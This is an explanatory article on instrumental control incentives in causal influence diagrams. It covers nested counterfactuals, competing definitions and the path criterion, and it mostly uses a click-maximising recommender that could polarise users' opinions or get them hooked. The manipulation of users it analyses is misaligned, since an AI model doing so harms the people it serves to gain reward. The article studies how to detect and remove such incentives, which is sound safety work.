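# Instrumental control incentives in causal influence diagrams, and their use in comparing reinforcement learning objectives

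## Decisions, causes and utilities in one diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph. Its nodes are variables, its arrows run from causes to effects, and special marks identify the decisions an agent makes and the utilities it tries to maximise. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out, preferably before any training starts, which parts of the world a training objective gives the agent reason to influence. If the agent's decision can change its utility by way of some variable, such as a user's opinions, the agent may have an instrumental control incentive on that variable.

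Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead use them to predict what an agent will do, given its objective and environment and assuming that it optimises well.

One of their two main examples is a content recommender, an algorithm that picks the posts a user sees. The posts shift the user's opinions, posts and opinions together determine how often the user clicks, and the objective counts only clicks. The designers want the algorithm to pick posts that suit the user's interests, without serving polarising material in order to make the user's clicks more predictable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), a preprint that went into the 2021 paper, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that reinforcement learning on social media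 "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable".

The objective can reward manipulating opinions even if it doesn't refer to them and nobody intends the manipulation. Whether it does depends on how posts, opinions and clicks affect one another, so the formal analysis starts with those causal relations.

### Structural causal models

Everitt and colleagues build on the structural causal model (SCM), which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The variables that the modeller wants to reason about are the *endogenous* ones: here the posts $D$, the opinion $O$ and the clicks $U$. Each has an *exogenous* partner, written $\varepsilon^D$, $\varepsilon^O$ and $\varepsilon^U$, which stands for everything the model leaves out, such as the user's upbringing or mood. A *structural function* computes each endogenous variable from its direct causes (its parents in the graph) and its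 exogenous partner:

$$O = f_O(D, \varepsilon^O), \qquad U = f_U(D, O, \varepsilon^U).$$

The last part of the model is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are the model's only source of randomness. Given their values, the functions determine everything else one variable at a time, and the calculation always ends because the graph has no cycles. Everitt and colleagues also require the exogenous variables to be independent of one another, so a common cause of two variables has to appear in the model as its own variable.

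Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Let the recommender choose between ten political posts and ten apolitical ones, and let an opinion be either strong or mild. For $\varepsilon^O$, take three kinds of user: 20% come away with strong opinions whatever they see, 40% do so only after political posts, and 40% never do. Users with strong opinions click on eight of the ten political posts, users with mild opinions on two. Everyone clicks on four of the apolitical ones. ($\varepsilon^U$ has no work to do in this version.)

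An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value. For example, $do(O = \text{mild})$ replaces the function $f_O$ with the constant "mild" and leaves every other function unchanged. The value that another variable then takes is its *potential response*, written with the intervention as a subscript. If the recommender shows political posts, $U_{O=\text{mild}}$ is two clicks for every user, including those who would otherwise have had strong opinions. An intervention can affect only variables downstream along the arrows, so making opinions mild changes the clicks but not the posts. Similarly, $O_d$, where $d$ stands for apolitical posts, is the opinion a user would hold under $do(D = d)$. This opinion is strong for the first 20% of users and mild for the rest.

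### Adding an agent

In a structural causal model (SCM), each variable has a function that determines its value, so an agent has nothing to choose. A causal influence diagram (CID) leaves some variables for the agent to choose. It is a directed acyclic graph with three kinds of node: decisions, usually drawn as squares; utilities, drawn as diamonds, with no outgoing arrows; and all other variables. An arrow into an ordinary variable or a utility means causal influence. An arrow into a decision, called an *information link*, means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it chooses.

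The simplest diagram of the recommender has arrows from posts to opinion, from posts to clicks and from opinion to clicks. A fuller version adds the user's original opinions and a model of those opinions. The model is available to the algorithm when it picks the posts.

The arrows a modeller leaves out matter as much as those drawn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses CIDs to study whether training can make an AI system report its beliefs honestly. Its example is an AI weather reporter that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, then answers questions. Sunshine influences the measurements, but the developers have no reading of sunshine itself, so they cannot grade an answer against it. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the utility node, which stands for the training objective.

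A CID shows how the variables in a problem are connected but gives no quantities. A structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim") adds the functions and probabilities for every variable except the decision. Many SCIMs share one diagram, since any set of functions that respects the arrows is compatible with it. The made-up click numbers above belong to one of the SCIMs that fit the three-arrow diagram.

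A SCIM leaves the decision's function unspecified until the agent supplies a *policy*. A policy is a rule $\pi$ that takes the agent's observations and a random input $\varepsilon^D$ and returns a choice, with the random input there in case the agent randomises. Once the policy is in place, the SCIM is an ordinary SCM, so interventions and potential responses work as before.

An *optimal policy* is one that maximises expected utility, summed over all utility nodes. In the recommender example, 60% of users have strong opinions after seeing political posts, so the expected number of clicks is $0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 2 = 5.6$. Apolitical posts bring an expected 4 clicks. The optimal policy is therefore to show political posts to everybody, and any random mixture of the two does worse.

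Information links can change this. Suppose the diagram also had a node for the kind of user, with an arrow into opinion and an information link into the decision. The best policy would then show political posts to the first two groups and apolitical posts to the users whose opinions never become strong, for an average of 6.4 clicks. In other models several policies tie for best, so a definition of incentives has to specify whether it applies to one optimal policy or to all of them.

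### Changing the opinions while the posts stay the same

Political posts get their 5.6 clicks through two effects. Users click on the posts they see, and those posts also change their opinions, which changes how they click. To separate the two effects, we can ask how often a user would click if they saw the political posts but held the opinions that apolitical posts would have given them.

In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest picturing two copies of the decision. One affects the world only through the variable of interest, here the user's opinions, and the other through every other route. The two copies are normally the same, but the thought experiment changes the first while holding the second fixed.

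The calculation goes user by user. Fix the exogenous values, that is, the kind of user. Work out the opinion under apolitical posts, $O_d$. Then go back to the posts that the policy really shows, force the opinion to the value just computed, and read off the clicks. The result is a *nested counterfactual*, so called because the value that the outer intervention imposes is itself the outcome of an intervention:

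$$U_{O_d}(\varepsilon) = U_o(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } o = O_d(\varepsilon).$$

It differs from $U_d$, the clicks when the posts really are apolitical. In the invented numbers, with the recommender following its optimal policy of political posts, the three quantities come out like this:

| Kind of user | Share | Clicks as things are, $U$ | Clicks with the opinions of $d$, $U_{O_d}$ | Clicks under apolitical posts, $U_d$ |
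|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always strong opinions | 20% | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Strong only after political posts | 40% | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Never strong opinions | 40% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | | 5.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

The first two columns of clicks differ only for the middle group, because only that group's opinions depend on the posts. If opinions stayed as apolitical posts would have left them, political posts would earn 3.2 clicks on average, fewer than the 4 that apolitical posts earn. In this example, political posts are therefore worth showing only because they affect people's opinions.

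Carey and colleagues illustrate the same construction with a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. That choice affects test results both directly and through attendance. If the lecture is not online, the nested counterfactual is the test result students would get without an online lecture if they attended as though they had one.

Nobody can observe such a quantity for a real user, who sees only one of the two sets of posts. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) sorts causal questions into three layers, called seeing, doing and imagining. A question about seeing is how often users who happened to see political posts click. A question about doing is how often users would click if someone made the recommender show political posts. A question about imagining is how often this user, who did see political posts, would have clicked if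 they had not. Nested counterfactuals belong to the third layer, and the structural functions are there to answer questions of that kind. *Causality: A Brief Introduction* (Hammond, Everitt and colleagues) says the main drawback of SCMs is that they need deterministic relationships between variables, which are often hard to establish in practice.

### Why correlations are not enough

An arrow in a CID means that intervening on the variable at its tail, while holding the others fixed, can change the variable at its head. Statistical association is a weaker relationship and can mislead about the direction of an effect.

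Bareinboim and colleagues use a clinic as an example. Physicians prescribe treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. The youngest 40% of the population would recover under treatment 0, but fewer would under treatment 1, say the youngest 30%, so treatment 0 is better. But an observer with only the clinic's records would find that nobody on treatment 0 recovered, since those patients were all old, while 37.5% of the patients on treatment 1 did. An agent that chose by these correlations would pick the worse treatment.

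In an example from Hammond and colleagues, the joint probability of "sprinkler on" and "grass green" factorises equally well with either as the cause, but the two causal models predict different effects of turning the sprinkler on. More observations of the same kind would not show which model is right.

Even knowing what every policy would lead to is not enough to identify incentives. Everitt and colleagues show two diagrams that imply the same joint distribution under every policy, although only one has an arrow from a variable $X$ to the utility. Some older definitions of a causal influence diagram accept both. In the recommender example, suppose every user who saw political posts ended up with strong opinions and no other user did. A diagram in which clicks depend on posts alone would then fit the records perfectly. But it would give the wrong prediction for the clicks of a user whose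 opinions someone had made milder while the posts stayed political, and nested counterfactuals involve this kind of case. The 2021 paper therefore requires every arrow in the diagram to be causal. Carey and colleagues cite an argument by Miller, Milli and Hardt that inferring incentives always requires causal assumptions of some kind.

The diagram's assumptions come partly from design choices. Designers decide what the objective counts and what the agent observes, so they know which arrows lead into the utility and into the decision. But the arrow from posts to opinions is a hypothesis about people, and it looks the same whether the effect is large or tiny. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results use only the structure of the diagram and cannot compare the strength of two incentives.

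### From one decision to many

The recommender so far picks posts only once, but many of the systems that worry safety researchers act repeatedly and learn by *reinforcement learning* (RL), which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. At each step the agent observes a *state*, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, and the action helps determine the next state. If the current state contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future, the set-up is a Markov decision process. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, an agent manages a stockroom. The state is whether the shelves are full, the action is whether to order more goods, and the reward is the day's profit.

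The sum of rewards over time is the *return*. RL usually discounts this sum by multiplying the reward on day $i$ by $\gamma^{i-1}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a profit on day ten counts for about 39% of the same profit on day one, and an expected profit of 0.1 a day forever has a discounted total of $0.1/(1 - 0.9) = 1$. An optimal policy in RL maximises expected return. For a recommender that runs for months, the state would include the user's present opinions, and the return on today's posts would include next month's clicks.

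The 2021 definitions and theorems assume exactly one decision. Everitt and colleagues write that one is enough for supervised learning, contextual bandits (problems where the agent sees some context, acts and immediately receives its reward) and the choice of a policy in a Markov decision process. Researchers have since worked on diagrams with several decisions, and related models cover several agents. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces that line of work back to the multi-agent influence diagrams of Koller and Milch.

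A modeller can apply the single-decision results to a problem with several decisions in two ways, but Everitt, Fox and colleagues see drawbacks in both. The first is to assume that all decisions but one follow fixed policies, which is doubtful if those policies would adapt. The second is to treat the agent's whole policy as one decision made at the start. This works only when there is a single agent, and the diagram then no longer shows which of the agent's actions an incentive belongs to.

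## What it means to have an instrumental control incentive

A recommender that already maximises expected clicks has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on its users' opinions if changing those opinions to what a different choice of posts would have produced, while keeping the actual posts the same, would change the expected number of clicks.

Definition 17 in the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues puts this into symbols. A SCIM with a single decision $D$ has an ICI on $X$, given the decision context $\mathbf{pa}^D$, when the inequality below holds for all optimal policies. Here $\pi^*$ stands for any one of those policies:

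$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} - \mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,] \;\neq\; 0.$$

$\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of all the utility nodes. The decision context $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is one set of values for the variables that the agent observes before it chooses, and the vertical bar means "given that it has observed them". The formula compares the utility that an optimal agent expects in that situation with the utility it expects in the nested counterfactual, where $X$ takes the value it would have had under decision $d$. The paper writes the two expectations on either side of a "not equal" sign, which is equivalent.

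Informally, an agent has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on $X$ if it would matter to the agent to choose its effect on $X$ separately from its other effects.

### A recommender with one post

A smaller recommender than the earlier one makes the arithmetic easy. It shows a single post, political ($D=1$) or apolitical ($D=0$), and observes nothing beforehand. The user's opinion simply follows the post, so $O = D$, and the number of clicks is

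$$U = 2 + 3O - D.$$

A strong opinion adds three clicks, while the political post itself loses one because it puts people off a little. The political post gets $2 + 3 - 1 = 4$ clicks and the apolitical one gets 2, so the only optimal policy is to show the political post.

Now reset the opinion, and only the opinion, to its value under $d = 0$. The post stays political, so $D$ is still 1 in the formula for clicks, but $O$ becomes 0:

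$$U_{O_0} = 2 + 3 \cdot 0 - 1 = 1.$$

Since 1 differs from 4, there is an ICI on the opinion.

The nested counterfactual is needed because comparing the 4 clicks with the apolitical post's 2 clicks would not show whether there is an ICI on the opinion. Suppose the formula were $U = 2 + 2D$ instead, so that users ignore their opinions when they click. The two posts would still earn 4 and 2 clicks, and the optimal policy would be the same. But resetting the opinion would leave the clicks at 4, so there would be no ICI on it.

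Carey and colleagues arrive at the expression $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ in two steps, using the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. They first consider whether setting $X$ by intervention would change utility, and then whether the decision can change $X$. Student illness meets only the first condition, because it affects test results through attendance but the lecturer cannot influence who falls ill. Attendance meets both conditions. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues informally describe the agent as both able and willing to control such a variable.

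A decision can affect $X$, and $X$ can affect utility, without there being an ICI on $X$. Suppose only furious users click more, and the available posts can make a calm user annoyed but never furious. Posts then affect opinions and opinions affect clicks, but no available post changes opinions in a way that affects clicks. The nested counterfactual correctly rules out an ICI here because it uses only values of $X$ that some decision would bring about.

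### What the agent has observed

Everitt and colleagues define an ICI relative to a decision context because the same agent can have one in some situations and not in others. For example, if the earlier recommender cannot tell its three kinds of user apart, its only context is the empty one. It has an ICI on opinion in that context because the reset cuts average clicks from 5.6 to 3.2.

If an information link lets the recommender observe the kind of user, there are three contexts. Users who always hold strong opinions see political posts, and resetting their opinions changes nothing because their opinions never depended on the posts. Users who never form strong opinions see apolitical posts, and again there is nothing to reset. The remaining users form strong opinions after seeing political posts, and resetting those opinions cuts clicks from eight to two. The recommender therefore has an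 ICI on opinion only in this third context.

The definition compares averages over whatever the agent does not know, and averages can hide effects that cancel. Here is a case built to do that. Political posts again change everyone's opinion, but the change makes half of the users click once more and the other half once less:

$$U = 2 + 2D + S \cdot O, \qquad S = +1 \text{ or } -1 \text{ with equal probability.}$$

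Suppose political posts earn 5 clicks from each user in one half of the audience and 3 from each user in the other half, an average of 4, while apolitical posts earn 2. If opinions are reset, every user clicks on political posts 4 times. The average is still 4, so there is no instrumental control incentive on opinion.

If the recommender observes $S$, political posts are still the better choice for both halves, so neither its behaviour nor its effect on anyone changes. But the comparison is now between 4 and 5 given $S=+1$, and between 4 and 3 given $S=-1$, so there is an ICI in both contexts. Slightly different numbers would prevent the exact cancellation, so this probably matters little in practice. It does mean that large effects on individual users can occur without an ICI.

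### Why every optimal policy has to pass

The phrase "for all optimal policies" makes a difference when several policies tie for best. Suppose an agent can take one of two actions. The first sets $X = 1$ and leaves $Y = 0$; the second sets $Y = 1$ and leaves $X = 0$. Utility is the larger of the two:

$$U = \max(X, Y).$$

Both actions give a utility of 1, so both are optimal. If the agent takes the first action, resetting $X$ to the 0 it would have had under the second lowers utility to $\max(0,0) = 0$. If the agent takes the second action, resetting $X$ to the 1 it would have had under the first leaves utility at $\max(1,1) = 1$, so the agent gains nothing from its influence on $X$. Since one optimal policy fails the test, there is no ICI on $X$. By symmetry, there is none on $Y$.

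The definition is strict because the analysis is based only on the objective and the environment, and these do not determine which of the tied policies an agent will end up with. If one of those policies does not use $X$, the objective does not require the agent to influence $X$, although it doesn't discourage the agent from doing so.

A designer can't conclude from the absence of an ICI on a variable that an agent won't control it to gain utility. Let $X$ represent whether a user is hooked on an app and $Y$ whether the user finds it useful, and suppose that either is enough to keep the user subscribed. There is no ICI on $X$, but an agent that learns the first action will keep its subscribers entirely by getting them hooked. An ICI on $X$ would appear if making the app useful lowered utility by even 0.01, because the first action would then be the only optimal one.

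### The alternative decision

Definition 17 does not specify which decision $d$ stands for, so the reader has to supply "for some $d$" or "for every $d$".

The definition must require the inequality for some $d$ rather than every $d$, because one possible value of $d$ is the decision the agent actually makes, and resetting $X$ to the value it already has changes nothing. In the recommender with one post, $d = 1$ gives $U_{O_1} = 4$, which equals $U$. Every model of this kind has at least one optimal policy that does not randomise, so the inequality would always fail for some $d$, and no variable could have an ICI. Requiring the inequality for every $d$ other than the actual decision would not help much. If the recommender had two political posts with the same effect on opinions, swapping one for the other would make no difference, and the ICI on opinion would disappear merely because the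 second post was available.

The 2020 preprint by Carey and colleagues already included the missing words. Under its Definition 6, there is a *control incentive*, as it was then called, on $X$ if, for every optimal policy, there exist a decision context with positive probability and an alternative decision $d$ for which the two expectations differ. The proofs fit this reading too, since Carey and colleagues show that a control incentive is possible by constructing a model and exhibiting a single alternative, $d = 0$.

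The position of "there exists" in the definition also matters. Suppose a robot lays out a pair of socks. It picks black or white, its choice sets the colour of both socks, and its utility is 1 if they match. Both colours are optimal. If the robot picks black, changing only the left sock to white breaks the match, and if it picks white, changing only the left sock to black does. So for every optimal policy there exists an alternative that matters, and by the 2020 wording there is an incentive on the left sock's colour. But no single alternative works for all the optimal policies, because setting the left sock to white changes nothing if the robot picked white, and setting it to black changes nothing if the robot picked black. Someone who read Definition 17 as requiring one $d$ for all policies would find no ICI here. The 2020 order is more sensible, since the robot's utility depends on the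 left sock's colour under either policy.

Definition 6 also differs from Definition 17 in where the context appears. The 2020 definition introduces the context after the policies, so each optimal policy can have its own. The 2021 definition fixes the context first, and every optimal policy must meet the condition in that same context. If "there exists $d$" stays after the policies, the same models contain an incentive somewhere under both definitions, although the later wording looks more demanding.

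To see why, suppose that no context has an ICI by the 2021 wording. Then for each context there is some optimal policy, possibly a different one each time, under which resetting $X$ makes no difference in that context. The agent could combine these policies by following, in each context, the policy for that context. The combined policy is still optimal because there is only one decision to make, so the agent's choice in one context doesn't affect the outcome in another. Resetting $X$ makes no difference under the combined policy in any context, so there is no incentive by the 2020 wording either. Conversely, if resetting $X$ makes a difference under every optimal policy in some context, then that context satisfies the 2020 wording. The 2021 wording also lets us say in which contexts the incentive is present.

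The definition has since changed again. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), includes a chapter written with Langlois, van Merwijk, Legg and Everitt that extends the 2021 paper. That chapter became the June 2025 revision of the 2020 preprint, retitled *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*. Its definition still begins with the context and omits $d$, but it applies to a set of variables instead of only one.

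| Version | Incentive on | Decision context | Alternative decision $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey and colleagues, 2020 | One variable | May differ between optimal policies | "There exists" |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2021 | One variable | Fixed before the policies | No quantifier |
| Carey, 2024 | A set of variables | Fixed before the policies | No quantifier |

Allowing ICIs on sets of variables helps with the $\max(X,Y)$ example. Suppose that agent also has a third action that leaves both variables at 0. Neither variable has an ICI by itself, because for each one there is still an optimal policy that doesn't rely on influencing it. But under any optimal policy, resetting both variables to their values under the third action lowers utility from 1 to 0, so there is an ICI on the pair. For the subscription app, this means that the agent has to make its users either hooked or well served,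 but the analysis doesn't determine which.

### "Not equal" rather than "greater"

In the recommender with one post, utility is 4 with the agent's influence on opinion and 1 without it. The definition of an instrumental control incentive requires only that the two utilities differ, so it also covers cases where the influence lowers utility.

Change the click formula to

$$U = 2 - 3O + 5D.$$

The political post now adds five clicks, while the strong opinion it produces removes three. The totals are still 4 clicks for the political post and 2 for the apolitical one, so the political post remains optimal. Showing the political post but resetting the opinion to its value under $d=0$ now gives $2 - 0 + 5 = 7$. Since 7 differs from 4, there is an ICI on opinion. But the recommender does not show political posts for their effect on opinions, since it would get more clicks if it could show them without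 changing opinions.

"Incentive" is an odd word for this, and not all the informal explanations fit. Carey's introduction describes ICIs as present where an agent can influence a variable and "thereby increase the expected utility", which suits the first formula better than the second. The 2020 preprint is closer to the mathematics. Carey and colleagues write there that, as a first approximation, a difference means the agent can benefit from controlling $X$ or would lose utility if it could no longer control it. Under the second formula, the benefit would come from the power to set opinions independently of the posts, which the agent does not have.

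An ICI on $X$ does not by itself establish that an agent influences $X$ in order to raise its utility. That is a question about intention and needs its own definition, although the sign of the difference, once calculated, partly answers it. An advantage of the wider definition is that when there is no ICI on $X$, some optimal policy neither gains nor loses, on average, through its effect on $X$.

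### The natural indirect effect

Statisticians had met the same problem in medicine. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) discusses a drug that gives some patients headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. To isolate the drug's direct effect, a researcher can hold aspirin intake fixed. The indirect effect, which comes through the aspirin, is harder to isolate because the direct arrow from drug to disease has no variable on it that the researcher could hold fixed to block it.

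Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken if treated. Any change in recovery must then come from the aspirin. The average change is the *natural indirect effect*. For a cause that moves from a reference value $x^*$ to a new value $x$, with an intermediate variable $Z$ and an outcome $Y$, it is

$$NIE(x, x^*; Y) = \mathbb{E}(Y_{x^*, Z_x}) - \mathbb{E}(Y_{x^*}).$$

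To compute the natural indirect effect, we hold the cause at $x^*$ and set $Z$ to the value it would take under $x$. If $x^*$ is the agent's optimal decision, $x$ the alternative $d$, $Z$ the variable $X$ and $Y$ the utility, this effect is the difference that Definition 17 requires to be nonzero. An ICI on $X$ is therefore a nonzero natural indirect effect of the decision on utility through $X$, under every optimal policy, as Everitt and colleagues point out. In the one-post recommender with the original formula, the effect is $1 - 4 = -3$.

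Another of Pearl's examples illustrates the nested counterfactual with a firm that wants to know what it would gain by bluffing a competitor into believing it has made some decision. The firm carries on as before, but the competitor reacts as though the firm had made the decision. Similarly, $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility the agent would get if $X$ responded to a decision that the agent had not made.

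The choice of reference can determine whether there is an indirect effect. In the earlier recommender with three kinds of user, starting from political posts gives an indirect effect of $3.2 - 5.6 = -2.4$. If we instead start from apolitical posts and give users the opinions that political posts would have produced, the indirect effect is zero, because everyone clicks on four of the apolitical posts whatever their opinions. An analyst who took apolitical posts as a neutral baseline would therefore conclude that the recommender gains nothing by changing opinions. Definition 17 avoids this by using what an optimal agent actually does as the reference.

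With that starting point, the direct and indirect effects also sum to the total effect. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the indirect effect with the treatment held at its active value, here political posts, and the direct effect with the intermediate variable held at its untreated value. Political posts get $5.6 - 4 = 1.6$ more clicks than apolitical ones, which is the sum of $5.6 - 3.2 = 2.4$ clicks gained through opinions and $3.2 - 4 = -0.8$ from the posts themselves. The two effects would not sum to the total if the indirect effect were defined with the treatment held at its inactive value.

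Nobody can observe a nested counterfactual for an individual user or patient. But Pearl shows that in an acyclic model with independent exogenous variables, which is what Everitt and colleagues assume, ordinary data can be enough to work out the average effect. In a simple model where nothing confounds the three variables, the indirect effect is

$$NIE(x, x^*; Y) = \sum_z \mathbb{E}(Y \mid x^*, z)\,\big[P(z \mid x) - P(z \mid x^*)\big].$$

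For the recommender, $x^*$ is political posts and $z$ is the user's opinion, which is strong for 60% of users after political posts and for 20% after apolitical ones. With eight clicks for a strong opinion and two for a mild one, the formula gives $8(0.2 - 0.6) + 2(0.8 - 0.4) = -2.4$, as before, but this time the calculation does not require knowing which users change their minds. It does assume independence, so the formula could give the wrong answer if some unrecorded trait made people both quicker to form strong opinions and more inclined to click.

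Before training, a designer may have only a diagram and no such data. The diagram alone doesn't determine whether there is an ICI, since $U = 2 + 3O - D$ and $U = 2 + 2D$ both fit the same three arrows and only the first produces one. Everitt and colleagues therefore use a weaker term for diagrams, saying that a diagram *admits* an ICI on $X$ if at least one SCIM compatible with it has an ICI on $X$ in some decision context. The one-post recommender shows that the three-arrow diagram admits an ICI on opinion.

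## The path criterion and why it holds

Whether a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) depends on all the models that fit it, and nobody could check them one by one because there are infinitely many. Everitt and colleagues proved that it is enough to trace the arrows. Theorem 18 in their 2021 paper states that a causal influence diagram with a single decision $D$ admits an ICI on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node $U$:

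$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U.$$

Each dashed arrow stands for a chain of ordinary arrows that all point forwards. The second chain can be empty, so $X$ may be the utility node itself.

The theorem can be applied with two searches of the diagram. The first follows the arrows forwards from the decision and marks every node it reaches, which gives the decision's descendants. The second follows the arrows backwards from the utility nodes and marks their ancestors, counting the utility nodes themselves. Leaving aside the decision itself, the diagram admits an ICI on exactly the nodes that have both marks. This works because a path from $D$ to $X$ and a path from $X$ to $U$ always join into one path, since in a graph without cycles the two can meet only at $X$. The searches avoid having to list the paths, and a large diagram can have an enormous number of them.

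The fuller diagram of the recommender also includes the user's original opinions and a model of them. Following the arrows forwards from the posts leads to the influenced opinions and the clicks, and following them backwards from the clicks leads to every other node. The influenced opinions and the clicks are therefore the two nodes with both marks. The original opinions also affect clicks, but they come before the posts, so the recommender can't change them.

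Information links don't affect which variables pass the test, because they point into the decision and a path that has left the decision cannot return to it. Giving the agent more to observe can still change whether a particular model has an ICI, and in which contexts.

For larger causal influence diagrams with a single agent, the open-source Python library PyCID has functions that compute incentives. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes the library and uses it mainly for diagrams with several agents. The user specifies the nodes and arrows, can attach a probability distribution or a function to each node, and can have the library draw the diagram.

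### Without a path there is no incentive

The proof has two directions. The first, *soundness*, is that if no path runs from $D$ through $X$ to a utility, then no model that fits the diagram has an ICI on $X$. When there is no such path, either no path runs from $D$ to $X$ or no path runs from $X$ to any utility.

Suppose that no path runs from $D$ to $X$. Fix the exogenous values $\varepsilon$, which in the recommender means picking one particular user, and compute the variables one at a time, causes before effects. A different decision can change a variable only by changing one of its parents, and any such chain of changes leads back to $D$. Since $X$ is not downstream of $D$, it takes the same value under decision $d$ as it does in fact: $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$. The nested counterfactual then forces $X$ to the value it already had, which changes nothing:

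$$\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon).$$

Suppose instead that no path runs from $X$ to any utility. The decision may change $X$, but forcing $X$ to any value $x$ does not change any utility, so $\mathcal{U}_x(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$ for all $x$. This includes $x = X_d(\varepsilon)$, so the same equation follows.

If the two utilities are equal for every $\varepsilon$, their averages are equal in every decision context, so there is no ICI. In the 2020 preprint, Carey and colleagues use a 1997 result by Galles and Pearl to infer missing effects from missing arrows. Galles and Pearl proved that result in much the same way, by going through the variables one after another.

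This argument proves more than Definition 17 requires. The definition compares averages under optimal policies, so an ICI can also be absent because effects on different users cancel. When the path is missing, the equation holds for each user separately, without any cancellation, and for every policy, optimal or not. Even a half-trained recommender that chooses posts poorly gets no clicks through a variable that lies on no path to clicks.

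In his thesis, Carey proves that the result extends to sets of variables. A diagram admits an ICI on a set if and only if at least one member lies on a path from the decision to a utility. Suppose a set contains two variables, one that affects utility but can't be influenced by the decision, and one that responds to the decision but doesn't affect utility. Resetting both leaves the first at its actual value, and changing the second doesn't affect utility, so combining them creates no incentive. In the earlier $\max(X, Y)$ example, where only the pair had an ICI, each variable lies on a path from the decision to utility.

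### With a path, some model has the incentive

The other direction of the proof, *completeness*, is that if there is a path, at least one model that fits the diagram has an ICI on $X$. Carey and colleagues prove this by building such a model.

Take a path $D = Z_0 \to Z_1 \to \dots \to Z_n = U$ on which $X$ is one of the nodes. Let every variable be either 0 or 1. Each node on the path after $D$ simply copies the node before it, and every variable off the path is always 0. Whatever the agent chooses therefore travels along the path unchanged, and total utility equals the decision:

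$$\mathcal{U} = D.$$

The only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. The agent's observations are all 0, because nothing it observes can lie downstream of its own decision, so there is only one context. Under the alternative decision $d = 0$, $X$ would have been 0. If $X$ is set to 0 while the agent still chooses 1, the nodes after $X$ copy the 0 through to the utility. The nested counterfactual utility is 0 and the actual utility is 1, so this model has an ICI on $X$.

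In the three-arrow diagram of the recommender, the construction gives $O = D$ and $U = O$. Users form a strong opinion if they see the political post, and they click once if their opinion is strong. The direct arrow from posts to clicks has no effect in this model.

The construction also works if every arrow must mark a real causal effect, because each idle arrow can be given an effect that occurs with some tiny probability. Choosing 1 is still the best policy, and the two expected utilities stay close to 1 and 0, so they remain different.

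Completeness means that no test using only the arrows can correctly rule out more incentives. Such a test would have to rule out an incentive on some variable that lies on a path, and the copying model would be a counterexample for that variable. To rule out more incentives, a modeller also needs facts about the functions and probabilities.

### A path without an incentive

Many models have the path and no incentive. Suppose that $X$ copies the decision and that utility depends on $X$ and on a fair coin $C$, which the agent cannot see:

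$$X = D, \qquad U = X \oplus C.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or" (xor), so $U$ is 1 if exactly one of $X$ and $C$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. Whichever value the agent chooses, $U$ is 1 with probability $\tfrac12$, so every policy is optimal with an expected utility of $\tfrac12$. Resetting $X$ to its value under the other decision also gives an expected utility of $\tfrac12$. The diagram admits an ICI on $X$ because it contains the path $D \to X \to U$, but this model does not have one.

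The agent's choice affects utility on each toss, since changing $X$ always changes $U$, but the agent can't tell which value will help. If an information link lets it see the coin, the best policy is to choose the opposite of $C$, which gives a utility of 1 every time. Resetting $X$ to the value it would have under the other choice now gives a utility of 0, so there is an ICI in both contexts.

A slightly biased coin would also work. If $C$ is 1 with probability 0.51 and the agent still can't see it, the best choice is $D = 0$, with an expected utility of 0.51. Resetting $X$ to 1 lowers this to 0.49. By Definition 17, the agent has an ICI on $X$, although the difference in expected utility is only 0.02.

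So exact balance of this kind is fragile. Carey's thesis cites a related result by Meek (1995), that variables a graph allows to be statistically dependent are dependent in almost all models with that graph. This doesn't establish that a diagram that admits an ICI will nearly always have one in practice, because the result covers models whose parameters can take any values, and real mechanisms often have thresholds and ties. In the example of the users who click more only when furious, and whom no available post can make furious, the ICI is absent without any finely balanced number.

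The test does not measure the size of the incentive, even when the incentive exists. The coin the agent can see, the slightly biased coin and the fair coin produce differences of 1, 0.02 and 0, but the path from decision to utility is the same for all three. Everitt and colleagues, in their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, leave how to quantify an agent's degree of influence to future work.

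If the diagram includes every arrow that exists in the world, a missing path guarantees that there is no instrumental control incentive. A path that is present shows only that there may be one, and a realistic diagram will have many such paths, because almost anything that posts do to a person, from their mood to how late they stay up, probably has some effect on how they click. The designer has to use data or judgement to decide which of these paths matter, or else change the objective to remove the worrying ones.

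### Counting predicted clicks instead of real ones

The path from posts to clicks through the user's opinions has two arrows. Carey and colleagues see little that designers can do about the first, from posts to opinions, because what people read affects what they think. Designers can change the second, from opinions to clicks, because they choose what the objective counts. Carey and colleagues propose rewarding the algorithm for *predicted* clicks, which a separate predictor computes from the posts and a model of the user's original opinions.

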